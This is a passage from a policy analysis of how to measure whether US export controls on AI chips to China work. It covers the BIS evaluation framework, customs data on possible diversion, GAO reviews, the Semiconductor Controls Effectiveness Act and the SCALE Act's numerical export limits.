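These questions test whether an objective is clear, but they do not require a baseline, a target or a date. The review, which did not cover export controls, credits sanctions with pushing Iran into nuclear talks in 2015 but does not estimate what Iran would have done without them. It also called for an "analytical construct" to assess sanctions programmes systematically. In 2025 a senior Treasury official told GAO that the department's economic analysis division, created in 2023, had no such construct. In January 2026 GAO still reported that agencies made no comprehensive assessments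 of whether sanctions met foreign policy goals.

### What carries over to AI chips

An auditor of the chip controls would face the same problem, because their aims are spread across rules, fact sheets and television interviews. BIS could reuse Commerce's price-estimate method by tracking the price of an H200 server in mainland China as a multiple of the American price, which would remove the effect of price rises that all buyers face. It could also report the most powerful chips separately, as GAO did with its upper tiers, so that large numbers of weak chips would not hide a shortage of strong ones.

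Commerce officials said that Russia could most easily get simple technologies, because many countries sell them. This counts in favour of controls on advanced AI chips, which few companies can make. But China, the target of the chip controls, was the main route around the Russian controls, and it has its own chipmakers and a far larger economy than Russia.

The biggest difference between the Russia controls and the AI chip controls is in the physical evidence. Investigators can count the foreign chips in a Russian missile, which links a controlled product to the use that officials wanted to prevent. Nobody can do this with an AI model, because nobody can tell from its weights which chips trained it, how many there were or who owned them. If a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can learn the model's size, but to estimate the compute they also need to know how much data it was trained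 on. For the rest, they depend on the developer's own account, such as DeepSeek's technical report on V3, and a developer that used smuggled chips would have good reason not to report them.

Trade figures are also less informative for AI. Russia needs new chips for every missile, so a fall in imports eventually limits how many missiles it can build. But a data centre can use the same chips for years, so a fall in China's imports leaves its existing compute in place. An evaluator would therefore need to estimate the total compute available to Chinese developers, including what they rent abroad, as well as each year's imports.

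GAO's method for estimating lost growth would not work well for frontier models either. With n comparison countries, the smallest p-value its test can produce is 1/(n + 1), so GAO's requirement of a value below 0.1 takes at least ten countries. Far fewer than ten have companies that train frontier models, and the United States would be a poor comparison because the controls also affect its own chipmakers and AI companies. An evaluator could get a larger sample by comparing Chinese companies that depended heavily on restricted chips with those that did not, although both groups might respond to the controls by sharing chips and methods.

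## How the Commerce Department and Congress propose to measure effectiveness

In 2025, BIS presented a general method for finding out whether its export controls work. In 2024, two senators had asked GAO to study whether the chip controls were effective, and in April 2026, two House members introduced a bill that would require a public judgment on whether each control is effective.

### The five steps of the BIS framework

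BIS built its method to comply with the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act). The act requires federal agencies to list the questions they need to answer to make policy, the data and methods they will use, and the obstacles they expect. *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, by Kevin Coyne, describes the method. Coyne directs BIS's Office of Technology Evaluation, whose job, according to BIS, is to evaluate the effectiveness of the agency's control system.

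A review goes through five steps:

1. Regime type: officials record whether the United States imposed the control alone, with a few partners, or through a wider group of countries.
2. Policy objective: they decide whether the control is meant to limit access to a technology or promote it.
3. Review stage: they note whether the rule has taken effect yet.
4. Control assessment: they write questions, then identify, collect and analyse the data to answer them.
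5. Policy implication: they implement the control, revise it, or leave it as it is.

The fifth step does not mention withdrawing a rule, although officials could treat withdrawal as a revision. BIS has since suspended the Affiliates Rule and rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework.

The second step comes closest to stating a purpose, but it has only two options. Military denial and slowdown both count as limiting access, so a reviewer would ask the same questions about a rule meant to keep sixteen chips from a missile laboratory and one meant to hold back DeepSeek. The January 2026 H200 rule doesn't fit either option well. Its text is about keeping China's computing capabilities below America's, which is limiting access, but the officials who argued for the sales wanted Chinese companies to keep buying. The reviewer's choice of option would decide whether $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one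 quarter counted for or against the rule.

Before a rule takes effect, officials ask whether they have picked the right technology to control, who makes its main components, whether a foreign supplier could make it, and whether another technology could do the same job. They also project how the rule will affect China's production and investment, how it will affect the market share of American and allied firms, and how people might evade it. These projections could serve as targets. If BIS had published a forecast in October 2022 of how many AI chips Huawei would make in 2025 with and without the rule, anyone could now compare that forecast with estimates of Huawei's output. However, the framework has no step for publishing projections or later checking them against results.

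### What BIS asks after a rule takes effect

| Topic | What officials examine |
|---|---|
| Trade | Whether the rule ended legal trade with restricted countries, and how far it limited shipments through third countries and smuggling |
| Manufacturing | The rival's production, supply chain and technical progress |
| Alternatives | Substitute technologies and other suppliers |
| National security impact | The rival's market share, home-grown research and investment |
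| Economic impact | Changes in the market share, competitiveness, investments and partnerships of American and allied firms |
| Administration and enforcement | Whether industry understood the rule, whether enough time has passed, how licence applications changed, how hard enforcement is, and whether other countries help |

These questions cover the early links of the causal chain well, including diversion and domestic substitution, and they address costs to American firms as well as benefits. The question of whether enough time has passed is also useful, but BIS would have to specify a number of months to make it a real test.

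The questions leave out the later links. Those on national security impact cover the rival's industry but not its weapons or AI models. A reviewer could answer every question without learning whether a Chinese military system was delayed or how far behind Chinese developers were. Ending legal trade is also an output, because BIS can do it by refusing licences. One economic question is what financial changes occurred after the action, and an answer would include changes the action did not cause.

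### Servers from Malaysia and computer parts from Vietnam

Coyne used customs data to try out the trade questions on AI hardware. Customs agencies sort goods with a shared system of numerical codes, and he chose codes that include GPUs or the servers that contain them. The last two columns of this table show the changes, recalculated from his dollar figures.

| Trade flow | Earlier month | Later month | Rise on the slide | Rise recalculated | Rise in dollars |
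|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports from Malaysia, code that includes GPU servers | $33.6 million (November 2023) | $405 million (December 2024) | 1,105.4% | 1,105% | $371 million |
| Chinese imports from Vietnam, code that includes GPUs | $334 million (November 2023) | $658 million (December 2024) | 91.4% | 97% | $324 million |
| US exports of GPUs to Malaysia | $0.83 million (July 2024) | $19.7 million (January 2025) | 2,270% | about 2,260% | $19 million |

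The slide's percentage for Vietnam does not match the dollar figures beside it. It would be about right if imports in November 2023 had been $344 million, so one of the numbers is probably a typing error.

The percentages also exaggerate the differences between the flows. Malaysia's percentage rise is more than eleven times Vietnam's, but the two rises are close in dollars because Malaysia started from a very low figure. The smallest flow has the largest percentage rise. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $19.7 million buys about 650 GPUs, fewer than BIS now lets a foreign data centre supply to Chinese customers without a licence. American export data also omit chips shipped directly from Taiwan.

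The Malaysian figure is still a good reason to investigate. If all $371 million had paid for smuggled servers at an assumed $300,000 each, it would have bought about 1,240 servers, or nearly 10,000 chips, in one month. Coyne also cites news reports in which Chinese resellers described buying Nvidia servers through companies in Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan that kept some and resold the rest. But a Singapore minister said officials did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination of servers that had gone there from Singapore.

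The figures do not measure the effect of a control, partly because of the months BIS chose. BIS announced the second set of chip controls on 17 October 2023, so November 2023 and December 2024 both fall after it, and comparing them shows nothing about conditions before. The charts start in July 2022, so BIS could have compared the average of the twelve months before the announcement with the average of the twelve months after it. Single months are also unreliable because one large delivery can double a small total, and buyers who expect a rule may rush their orders, which leaves the following weeks unusually quiet. Comparing exports before and after the controls is even harder for American GPUs, because the government created their export code in January 2024, after both sets of controls, and has no earlier figures under it.

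The customs codes are also too broad. The Malaysian category covers processing units for computers, so it includes ordinary servers with no AI chips. It would also include servers built with the H20, which Nvidia could legally sell to China throughout 2024. The Vietnamese category covers computer parts and accessories. Coyne himself notes that manufacturers had expanded GPU production in Vietnam, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand over the previous year, and some of the rise may be legal trade from those new factories.

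The third weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Demand for AI servers grew quickly almost everywhere in 2024, so Malaysia would probably have sold more to China even without diversion. A simple correction uses a comparison flow that smuggling is unlikely to affect, such as Malaysian exports of the same goods to Germany and Japan:

unexplained rise = M₁ − M₀ × (C₁ / C₀)

M₀ and M₁ are China's imports from Malaysia in the earlier and later periods, and C₀ and C₁ are the same figures for the comparison flow. If, hypothetically, the comparison flow had grown fourfold, China's imports would have reached $134 million by growing at the same rate, which leaves $271 million to explain. Customs records often include quantities as well as values, and the price per unit would help narrow down the possible explanations, because a server with eight H100s costs many times as much as an ordinary one.

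Even a proven rise in diversion would not show that the controls had failed. Buyers have no need to route chips through Malaysia until a government blocks direct shipments, so almost any control will increase shipments through third countries. Success on the slowdown goal depends on how many restricted chips reached Chinese users by all routes, compared with how many would have reached them without the rule.

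### Refrigerator parts and missile contracts

BIS was more cautious about a 2024 control on the cryogenic cooling systems used in quantum computers. American exports to China in the relevant category fell by 31.8 percent after companies had to comply in November 2024. Coyne judged that it was too early to assess the control and that the data were inconclusive because the customs code covers parts for all kinds of refrigerators and freezers. He didn't give this caveat for the server figures, although a broad code weakens them in the same way.

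He suggests that BIS ask the US International Trade Commission, which maintains American tariff codes, to create a more specific code. That would improve data on US exports but do little to improve data on trade from Malaysia to China. Countries share only the first six digits of a code and add their own digits after that, so an American change would not appear in Chinese or Malaysian records. A new code for GPUs would also have to separate chips by performance, or it would mix gaming cards with B300s.

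Coyne's example of a policy meant to promote access is the 2024 easing of licence requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom under the AUKUS security partnership. His evidence is a list of defence deals announced afterwards. One is relevant because Lockheed Martin said AUKUS had made possible the technology-sharing it needed to develop its Mako missile in Britain. The list also includes a $3 billion American contract for Trident missiles, which Britain has bought from the United States for decades and would almost certainly have kept buying under the old licence rules.

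The charts on chipmaking equipment track how much four large suppliers earn in China. Coyne includes a report that Japan's own curbs had not affected Tokyo Electron's sales, because Chinese customers had changed their plans. A reviewer trying to limit China's access might read this as a sign of failure, while one worried about allied firms' market share would be pleased. The framework has no rule for deciding between these readings.

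### Targets for activity, not for results

The framework sets no target for any of its topics, so there is nothing to compare a finding with, whether it is that smuggling fell by a fifth or that Huawei's output doubled. The Commerce Department has set BIS some numerical goals elsewhere. *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology* commits the bureau to contacting at least 2,500 companies, governments and other parties by September 2025, to increasing enforcement outcomes by 15 percent, and to increasing the number of end-use checks. These are all outputs. A 15 percent rise in enforcement outcomes could mean that investigators were doing better or that more people were breaking the rules.

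BIS faces a hard measurement problem. Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025) quotes Matthew Borman, who had helped lead the bureau's work on that goal, as saying it is "relatively easy to put controls in place" but much harder to anticipate the consequences and watch them close to real time. This is a good reason to choose indicators and record their values before a rule takes effect, since officials cannot easily collect a baseline afterward.

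### What senators asked GAO to study

In a letter dated 23 January 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked GAO to study how effective the 2022 and 2023 chip controls were "in preventing China from either acquiring or developing the capacity to manufacture" certain advanced chips (Senator Romney's office, 2024). That wording came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It describes an outcome in China, and an auditor could have looked for evidence about it.

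The letter then listed five questions:

- how far BIS had got in implementing the rules, and what difficulties it had met;
- how well American agencies worked together on enforcement;
- how much allied governments helped to stop diversion;
- how allies were using their own controls to limit the flow of chips and equipment to China;
- what problems companies had in complying.

None of the five is about how many advanced chips China could buy or make. The senators explained that effectiveness would depend on compliance, enforcement and allied support. A rule can meet all of these conditions for success and still achieve little, for example if Chinese factories can supply a good enough substitute.

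For *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, issued on 2 December 2024, GAO analysed 145 public comments, interviewed four chip companies, two industry associations and an outside lawyer, and spoke to officials from seven departments. It sorted the companies' complaints into ten categories, including unclear wording, the cost of compliance and lost business, and described six kinds of action BIS had taken in response. GAO wrote in its methods section, "We did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives."

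Two of the findings show that compliance does not necessarily make the controls effective. BIS officials told GAO that companies were generally complying because they were submitting the required licence applications. Smugglers do not apply for licences, so this evidence covers only the firms least likely to break the law. BIS and one industry interviewee also mentioned chips that companies had redesigned to fall just below the thresholds. These redesigns complied fully with the rules but did little to keep strong chips from Chinese buyers.

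Some companies also said that foreign firms were replacing American products in their supply chains. This would matter a great deal for the market-share goal, but GAO recorded it as a compliance challenge and did not try to measure how much business American firms had lost.

A law enacted in August 2025 improved the data available on licensing by requiring BIS to report to Congress on certain licence applications, according to a law firm's summary, Thompson Hine's *President Trump Signs Law Requiring Annual Report on Export Licenses* (2025). The reports name the applicant, the item, its value, the end user and the decision, and give the date, place and result of any end-use check. Those results could show where goods went after approval, which the inspector general's audit of licences did not examine. Only aggregate statistics can be made public.

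### A verdict on every control

U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8287, would go much further. Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, introduced it with Darrell Issa, a California Republican, on 15 April 2026. As introduced, it would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to write a report within 360 days of the bill becoming law, in coordination with the head of BIS and the Director of National Intelligence.

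The report would start with an inventory of all American export controls on semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Each entry would include a description of the control, the date it began, whether other countries had adopted it too, and whether it is a control on a technology, an end use or an end user. The bill then requires eight lines of analysis, with quantitative evidence "to the maximum extent practicable".

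| Line | What the report must analyse | Goal it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| A | The intended goal or stated purpose when the control began | All |
| B | Effect on China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities | Military denial |
| C | Effect on China's ability to develop, make and acquire advanced chips | Slowdown |
| D | Effect on the Chinese chip industry, its revenue and its global market share | Market share |
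| E | Effect on Chinese AI, including computing capacity, model usage and data processing | Slowdown |
| F | Effect on American firms' revenue and market share, and who gained any revenue they lost | Market share |
| G | Effect on long-term American technology leadership and competitiveness | Market share |
| H | A verdict on whether the control has worked, and still works, judged by the security aim stated for it | Depends on line A |

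The report would also have to cover whether supplies from outside the United States had undermined each control, and whether those supplies came from China or from allies. It would list the most successful controls and, separately, any that had failed to constrain China while doing disproportionate harm to American industry, with an explanation of why each had failed. It would also include recommendations for refining the controls, strengthening enforcement and closing diversion loopholes. The report would have to be unclassified and on the department's website, although it could have a classified annex.

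Line F comes close to measuring d, the amount of Chinese-made compute that each unit of American sales displaces. If, hypothetically, American firms lost $20 billion of sales and Chinese firms gained $8 billion of that business, they would have replaced two fifths of the lost sales by value. But the bill covers only whether the revenue went to allied or Chinese companies. It leaves out sales that nobody made, the other $12 billion in this example, which is the outcome that supporters of the slowdown goal hope for.

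Line E leaves out the quality of Chinese models, although its list of examples is open-ended and could include it. Model usage is a poor measure of a lead at the frontier, because a weaker model can have many users if it is cheap or free.

Judging each control separately would be the hardest part of the evaluation. The October 2022 rule restricted both AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and the two restrictions push Huawei's output in opposite directions. An evaluator might estimate their combined effect but would struggle to estimate each one separately. GAO had the same difficulty with the sanctions on Russia. The bill also does not specify whether the inventory should include controls that BIS has since replaced or suspended, such as the 2022 test based on a chip's connection speed.

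### From a unanimous vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 on 22 April 2026, according to LegiList's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026). A requirement to study the controls is easy to support because members who want stricter rules and those who want looser ones can each expect the evidence to support their view.

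Stanton then tried to attach the report to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), drafted in June, repeats the introduced bill's reporting requirements but drops its opening statement that the controls are critical to national security and have already affected China's military modernisation, chip industry and AI development. The omission is an improvement, because a study of whether the controls had an effect should not begin with Congress declaring that they did.

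The amendment never reached a vote on the House floor. Members could offer only amendments approved by the House Rules Committee, and Stanton's is not among the roughly 320 listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The House passed the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026)). Negotiators from the two chambers can still add provisions that missed the House floor, so the Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act could still pass as part of the defence bill. As a separate bill, it has gone no further than committee approval, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026).

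### What the bill would settle and what it would leave open

The main improvement is that the government would have to write down the purpose of each control. Auditors of the chip controls would then not have to search press releases for it, as GAO did for the Russia measures. The assessments of effectiveness would also be public, and the requirement to list failures would make it harder for officials to report only successes.

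People may still disagree about a rule's purpose even if it is recorded. BIS justified the October 2022 rule by citing China's military modernisation, weapons work and surveillance. Rep. Greg Stanton, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that the controls "were designed to constrain China's AI and high-end chip development" (*Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*, published by his office). An assessment that follows the rule's text would have to judge it by what the Chinese military can do, while one that follows Stanton's statement would have to judge it by Chinese chips and models. The verdict in line H covers only a "stated national security objective", so it would also leave out the market-share argument for the H200 rule.

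The bill has no targets either, so officials would see the evidence before deciding how large an effect makes a control effective. One official could point to the shortages that Costello found among Chinese military buyers and call the October 2022 rule effective, while another could point to their continuing purchases and call it a failure. The bill would allow both conclusions. Congress could reduce this freedom by requiring officials to publish an indicator and a passing value for each control before they collect the results, though those values would still come years after the controls began. The SCALE Act, a separate bill, writes numbers into the export limits themselves.

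The agencies would also be judging their own work. Commerce drafts the chip rules, and according to GAO the State Department reviews proposed rules and licence applications and helps decide which companies go on the Entity List. State's intelligence bureau does not write export rules, so it has more distance from them than BIS does, and the Director of National Intelligence has more than either. But all three officials answer to the president whose policies they would be grading. State also told GAO in the Russia audit that it objected to fixed, measurable outcomes. GAO works for Congress, so Congress could ask it to check the finished report.

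The bill requires only one report. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the report would be due by 26 December 2027, and BIS could change the rules again soon after. One report cannot show whether an indicator is rising or falling, so its figures would be most useful as a baseline for a second report that measures the same things.

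## The SCALE Act: export limits tied to numbers

The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or SCALE Act, would write numerical limits on AI chip exports into law and tie them to how many chips China has and how good its own chips are. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced it as H.R. 8306 on 15 April 2026, the same day Stanton introduced his bill to evaluate the controls.

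Moolenaar had argued for the idea since the H20 dispute of July 2025, when he asked Lutnick to stop setting limits by comparison with American chips and to allow only chips slightly better than those China could already make. A month later, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he proposed adding a cap on China's total compute. He wrote that export policy had to "balance various objectives", including keeping China dependent on American hardware and limiting its AI.

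The bill has not left committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in August 2026. It is not among the chip measures headed for the annual defence bill, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) listed in July as the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed those measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It would also put the H200 rule's controls into law, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

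### How the limits would work

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence would have to publish metrics for AI hardware, including processing power, connection speed and memory. They would then report to Congress on how much hardware China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba make, own and rent. Within a year, the Secretary would set export limits from that report, and would reset them at least annually:

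- **Ceiling for each chip.** No exported chip may exceed 110 percent of the performance of the best chip that an adversary makes at scale.
- **Test of scale.** A Chinese chip counts only if factories make enough of that one model to meet at least 25 percent of the adversaries' annual demand for AI hardware. Prototypes do not count.
- **Default.** If no chip passes the test of scale, officials must refuse every application.
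- **Limit on the total.** Officials apply a presumption of denial if a sale would push adversary hardware above 5 percent of the AI hardware in the United States.

The bill requires a "policy of denial" for exports above the ceiling, which leaves less room for exceptions than a presumption of denial. Exporters still have no right to a licence for sales below the ceiling. The bill expressly does not direct the Secretary to approve any sale, and the Entity List would still apply.

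Suppose the best mass-produced Chinese chip has a TPP of 12,000. The ceiling is 110 percent of that, or 13,200, so the bill bars an H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800. The ceiling rises as the Chinese chip improves, and the H200 fits under it once the Chinese chip reaches about 14,400. This example uses TPP alone, and an H200 could still fail on memory or connection speed if the Secretary applied the 110 percent limit to each metric separately.

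The test of scale matters just as much. If Chinese demand is 2 million chips a year, also an invented figure, a model must sell 500,000 to count. If China made 300,000 of a 15,000-TPP chip and sold 450,000 of the older 12,000-TPP chip, neither would count. Chinese factories would be meeting more than a third of demand, yet officials would have to refuse all exports because no single model qualified. Growth in demand could also disqualify a model, because sales of 600,000 meet 30 percent of a demand of 2 million but only 20 percent of 3 million.

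### Market share and slowdown in one bill

Moolenaar's bill opens with seven policy aims. One is to keep foreign adversaries reliant on American and allied AI hardware and software, and another is to hold back their own chip production by "crowding out their domestic markets". Both belong to the market-share goal. The last, which belongs to the slowdown goal, is to prevent any adversary from building up a quantity of AI hardware that "approaches parity" with the United States.

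The 110 percent ceiling serves the market share goal where sales do the least harm to the slowdown goal. A Chinese buyer who can already get a 15,000-TPP chip at home gains little from an American one rated at 16,500, and Nvidia gets the order. In Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025), Moolenaar argued that such a benchmark would also keep the PLA from leaping ahead with American chips far better than China's own.

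The ceiling is a poor way to crowd out Huawei, however. American firms could sell only after a Chinese chip model had captured, or could supply, a quarter of the market, and by then its maker would already have customers, revenue and software users. The American chips would be at most 10 percent better, and if the 25 percent tariff still applied, they could easily cost more for the same performance. A supporter of the market-share goal would want to sell earlier, while Chinese chips were still weak.

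The 5 percent limit serves the slowdown goal, because chips that each add little can add a lot in bulk. Moolenaar warned in his letter of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that controls on individual chips cannot stop a buyer from pooling many weaker ones or renting equivalent compute, and the limit also addresses this weakness.

The simple delay model used earlier shows roughly how strict a 5 percent cap is. If the leader's effective compute grows fourfold a year and the follower has 5 percent of it, the follower is about 26 months behind. At 10 percent, the figure in Moolenaar's letter, the delay is about 20 months. Both estimates assume that the two countries spread their compute in the same way. If China had 5 percent of American compute and put it all into one laboratory, while American compute were split equally among five, the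 Chinese laboratory would have a quarter as much as each American one, and the delay would be 12 months. Neither the bill nor the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) explains why the cap went from 10 percent to 5.

The two limits also move in opposite directions as China's chip industry grows. When China makes a better chip, the ceiling rises and American firms can sell stronger ones. When China makes more chips, they use up the 5 percent, and every unit China makes for itself cancels the room created by 20 new units in the United States. American firms could therefore be allowed to sell a better chip in the same year that Chinese production leaves no room for them to sell any.

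### Five percent and 50 percent

The H200 rule's 50 percent cap and the bill's 5 percent figure are shares of different things, so the rule is not necessarily ten times looser.

| | H200 rule | SCALE Act's limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| What officials count | Exports of one chip model to China and Macau | All AI hardware in adversary countries, or that their companies can use from abroad |
| What they compare it with | Shipments of the same model to American customers | All AI hardware in the United States for use there |
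| Do Huawei's chips count? | No | Yes |
| Do rented chips abroad count? | No | Yes |

In the earlier example, American customers had bought 2 million H200s, so the H200 rule would let 1 million go to China. If all the AI hardware in the United States is equivalent to 16 million H200s, the SCALE Act would let adversaries have the equivalent of 800,000 in total. If they already had 700,000, only 100,000 more could be exported. The bill also repeats the 50 percent cap as a condition that exporters must certify, so a sale would have to meet both limits.

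Real estimates suggest there would be no room for exports. ChinaTalk's lowest estimate of China's compute, 1.8 million H100-equivalents, is 9 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, and not all of those are in the United States. Moolenaar's letter made China's share look much smaller by comparing Huawei's expected output of 200,000 chips in 2025 with 14 million American chips, but his proposed cap also covered the chips China had imported.

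Officials must presume denial if a licence "would cause" the total to exceed 5 percent, but a licence cannot cause that if the total is already above 5 percent. An exporter's lawyer might therefore argue that the presumption never applies once China is over the limit. Congress could prevent this by adding "or if it already exceeds".

The definition of adversary hardware could change the result even more. It includes hardware "accessible to any entity of concern" through remote access, but does not specify whether this means the chips that Chinese companies rent or all the chips that cloud providers would be willing to rent to them. It also treats any firm with more than 10 percent ultimate Chinese ownership as an entity of concern, whereas the Affiliates Rule required 50 percent.

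### Goodhart's law and the A800

Tying a law to a number gives people a reason to change that number. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law, as it is usually stated today, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it is used as a target. For instance, a school judged only on exam results can drill its pupils for the exam, which makes the results a worse measure of what the pupils know.

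Nvidia's A800 and H800 are the clearest example of chips redesigned to avoid export controls. The October 2022 rule covered only chips that met both its TPP and connection-speed thresholds. Until then, Nvidia's best chips had been fast in both respects, so the two numbers together were a fair sign of a strong AI chip. Nvidia avoided the rule by cutting the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the result as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with the same kind of cut.

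According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the silicon was basically identical to that of the restricted versions. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which many physics simulations need but AI training does not. This made it worse than the H100 for some weapons research, while its usefulness for AI fell much less than one would expect from its connection speed.

DeepSeek then recovered much of the remaining loss when it trained V3 on H800s, by reorganising the work so that training depended less on fast data exchange between chips. Moolenaar alleged in a January 2026 letter that Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical support to do this, MeriTalk reports. The connection speed BIS chose in 2022 no longer separated chips that could train a near-frontier model from chips that could not.

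BIS closed this route in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20, L20 and L2, designed to fit the new limits. Nvidia was following the law in each case, and a firm will design products to fall just below a limit when exceeding it would mean losing billions of dollars in sales.

### Who could game the SCALE Act's numbers

American chipmakers could tune their specifications again. Using several metrics makes this harder than it was in 2022, but designers can still improve what the metrics leave out, such as how well a chip handles low-precision numbers or how easily it runs existing software. The Secretary could not change the metrics until 24 months after the first report to Congress, so the first change might have to wait until almost three years after the bill became law. Even then, either of two congressional committees could block a change to an existing metric.

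The definition of AI hardware leaves a larger gap. It covers only items in the 3A090 and 4A090 control categories and related entries, plus anything the Secretary adds. The H20 falls outside 3A090, so unless the Secretary designated it, the 5 percent calculation would omit the many H20s in China, along with any future chip designed to stay below the same threshold. Moolenaar's letter warned about these sub-threshold chips.

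China could manipulate the estimates of its own industry, but its incentives conflict. Hiding output would leave more room under the 5 percent limit, but might stop its best chip from passing the test of scale, which would end all sales. Overstating output would have the opposite effects. China would gain most from exaggerating the output and performance of one flagship model while hiding its total stock. Beijing could get a similar result without lying by telling factories to concentrate on a single model.

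In *Moolenaar* (2025), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China said that available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip had been made in Taiwan and South Korea. The bill excludes chips made outside China from its definition of indigenous production, so officials would have to find out where each batch was made. Advertised specifications can also mislead. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C fell well short even of the older H100. A ceiling based on peak figures would be too high if the Chinese chip rarely reached its peak.

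Nvidia would have a new reason to overstate Chinese abilities, because a stronger Huawei would mean a higher export limit. Nvidia has already told the US government that Huawei could meet global demand for AI chips. US officials could also influence the result, because the Secretary estimates the demand figure used in the test of scale. Moolenaar's 2025 letter proposed basing the limits on an intelligence assessment of at least medium confidence, but the bill does not require one.

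The ceiling may not fall from one period to the next unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat requires it. This gives companies the stability the bill promises, but it would make an overestimate of a Chinese chip hard to correct, because the inflated ceiling would become the minimum for later years. The provision also conflicts with the default rule. If a Chinese model qualified in 2028 but none did in 2029, the default rule would require officials to refuse everything, while this provision would keep the old ceiling in place.

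Numerical limits can be useful despite these problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building rule enforcement into AI chips, argues that technical thresholds are always imperfect but workable, and cites the existing American chip controls as an example. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute every year, so a fixed limit weakens over time. The paper still expects developers with more compute to stay ahead, which favours a relative limit like the 5 percent rule.

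A fixed limit is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate Chinese output. S. 4456, a Senate bill, would control chips that reach set values, such as a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second. Officials could update those values only after at least 24 months. Companies would know the exact limits and could design chips to stay under them, as Nvidia did in 2022.

### Thresholds and indicators

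Officials use a threshold to decide what to do with an application, and an indicator to judge whether the policy is achieving its goal. In the job-training example, the rule that only people under 25 may enrol is a threshold, and the share of young people in work is an indicator. Officials could enforce the age limit perfectly and still not know whether youth employment had risen.

The 110 percent ceiling is only a threshold. BIS could refuse every chip above it for five years while Chinese developers caught up using domestic chips, rented compute or better methods. A rise in the ceiling doesn't show whether licensing is working either, since it mainly reflects progress at Huawei and SMIC.

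The 5 percent figure could serve both as a threshold for refusing sales and as an indicator of whether the United States was keeping its lead in compute, though it would not show whether Chinese models or weapons had fallen behind. Goodhart's law is most dangerous when one figure has both uses. Officials who wanted to approve a sale would have a reason to choose a low estimate of China's compute, and the same estimate would make the policy look successful. The share could also fall because American companies had built more data centres, with no change in China, or rise because of smuggling and Chinese production that no licence decision could prevent.

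One safeguard would be to judge the policy by evidence not used in licensing, such as the price of rented chips in China or the time Chinese developers take to match American models. Another would be to have someone outside the executive branch make the estimate.

The required report to Congress would be more useful for evaluation than the limits. It would break down the hardware installed in China by quarter and by whether its designer was Chinese or foreign, and separately estimate what Chinese companies own or can rent elsewhere. With a few years of these figures, an evaluator could track domestic substitution and the compute gap, and begin to estimate how many Chinese chips each American sale displaces. Under the bill, officials must publish the metrics but need only send the report to congressional committees, so outside researchers might never see the figures.

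## How to write a purpose that can be tested

The SCALE Act's report would give Congress figures on China's compute, but the bill does not set out what those figures should be if the controls are working. Officials can set that standard themselves by writing a purpose with seven parts before a rule takes effect:

1. the aim: whom the rule should affect, what should change, and by what date;
2. the causal links between the rule and that change, with the assumption behind each;
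3. an indicator for each link, with its source, baseline and target;
4. the counterfactual, or what officials expect to happen without the rule;
5. a cost limit, the most that American companies should lose for the sake of the aim;
6. the result that would count as failure, and the decision that follows from it;
7. an evaluator from outside the agency that wrote the rule.

Most of this is ordinary evaluation practice. Under UK government guidance, evaluators should begin by asking what a policy aims to achieve, by when and for whom. The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* says a theory of change should cover outside influences and rival explanations, and notes that parts of such theories are often untestable. If officials cannot name an indicator for a link, they should rewrite the link. None of the rules and bills described so far contains the sixth part,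 which stops officials from deciding afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

### The slowdown goal in full

Suppose that in December 2026 officials write a purpose for two years of tight limits on chip exports and remote access, and that BIS also stops approving H200 sales. The numbers below are invented unless a source is given.

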